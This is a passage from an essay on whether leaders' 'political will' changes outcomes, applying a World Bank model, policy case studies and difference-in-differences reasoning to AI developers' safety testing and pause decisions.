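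*A Theory of “Political Will” for Reforms* (Karpuska and Khemani, 2026), a World Bank paper, gives the third reply, a mathematical model. Earlier models mostly explained bad policy as a result of elections. In those models, politicians may keep a policy they know is inefficient in order to please uninformed voters. In the new model, voters want efficient policies, and the prospect of re-election pushes politicians towards reform. Reform can still fail, because the people who go into politics may be "status-quo" types rather than reformers. They may even risk losing an election to defend an inefficient policy, because a reputation for sticking to it helps their political careers after they leave office.

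In the model, a reformer and a status-quo type choose different policies even with the same voters and the same elections, so political will can, in principle, explain differences that re-election incentives can't. The model can't show how often this happens, though Karpuska and Khemani offer case studies to suggest that it does happen. They also count career concerns as part of political will, and a critic could fairly argue that those are incentives too.

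This kind of selection may also matter for AI. Someone who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to found a company to build it, and a researcher who comes to think so may resign. The people left to decide whether to pause could then be less willing to pause than AI researchers in general, even if nobody's commitment ever changed.

### What would show that commitment makes a difference

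A claim that commitment caused a result is also a claim about what would have happened without it. For HIV, Fox and colleagues ask what the infection rate in a strongly committed country would have been if its commitment had been weak. Nobody can observe that rate, so researchers look for a substitute.

Comparing a country or company before and after its commitment changed is better than comparing it with others at a single moment, because much about it stays the same. But other things change over time too. Researchers therefore subtract the change in a comparison group that was not affected:

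effect = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

Here *T*₀ and *T*₁ are the results for the affected company before and after the change, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are those for the comparison group. Suppose a developer gets a new chief executive who cares more about safety, and the time it gives outsiders to test each model rises from 10 days to 30. At similar developers it rises from 12 days to 22. The estimated effect of the new chief executive is 20 − 10 = 10 days. This estimate is right only if the developer's testing time would otherwise have risen as much as the others' did.

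The reason for a change of leader also matters. If a board hires a cautious chief executive because it has already decided to be careful, that decision explains both the appointment and any extra testing that follows. A change caused by an unexpected death or illness is more informative, because its timing has nothing to do with policy.

Pedley describes two changes of personnel. In Ghana, the minister for women and children's affairs opposed a bill on domestic violence. Her successor, who came from civil society, supported the campaign for it, and the bill eventually became law. In the Canadian city of Guelph, the council's main advocate of letting residents help decide its budget left at short notice. Three officials continued the work at some risk to their careers, and the council agreed to give more money to poorer neighbourhoods. The Ghanaian case suggests that it matters who holds an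 office, while the Canadian one suggests that commitment can outlast the departure of its main advocate. Neither case has a comparison group, so both are only suggestive.

The clearest AI case is the change of US president in January 2025. Neither the technology nor the competition changed overnight, so Donald Trump's views are the obvious explanation for why he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. His views explain less of what followed, such as the voluntary scheme for examining advanced models that his administration ordered in June 2026. That scheme seems to reflect a change of mind in favour of safety, but it is easy to explain an action that way after the event.

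AI developers offer even fewer opportunities. Founders still run most of the leading ones, so the top leader seldom changes. Less senior people leave, but often because of a dispute over policy, as the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team did. In those cases, the departure can't be treated as an independent cause of what the company did next. Models, laws and rivals also change so quickly that a company can be in a very different position a year later.

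Developers also react to each other, so they make a poor comparison group. If rivals respond to the new chief executive in the example by adding 6 days of testing, the estimated effect will fall from 10 days to 4, even though her real influence was greater because it extended to the rivals.

Luck is also hard to rule out with only nine companies. If one company changes its leader and then increases its testing more than the other eight, the chance of that happening is one in nine even if leaders make no difference. If two companies change leaders and then show the two largest increases, the chance falls to one in 36. Researchers would still need to know how much testing all nine companies did before and after the changes, and most of the companies do not publish this.
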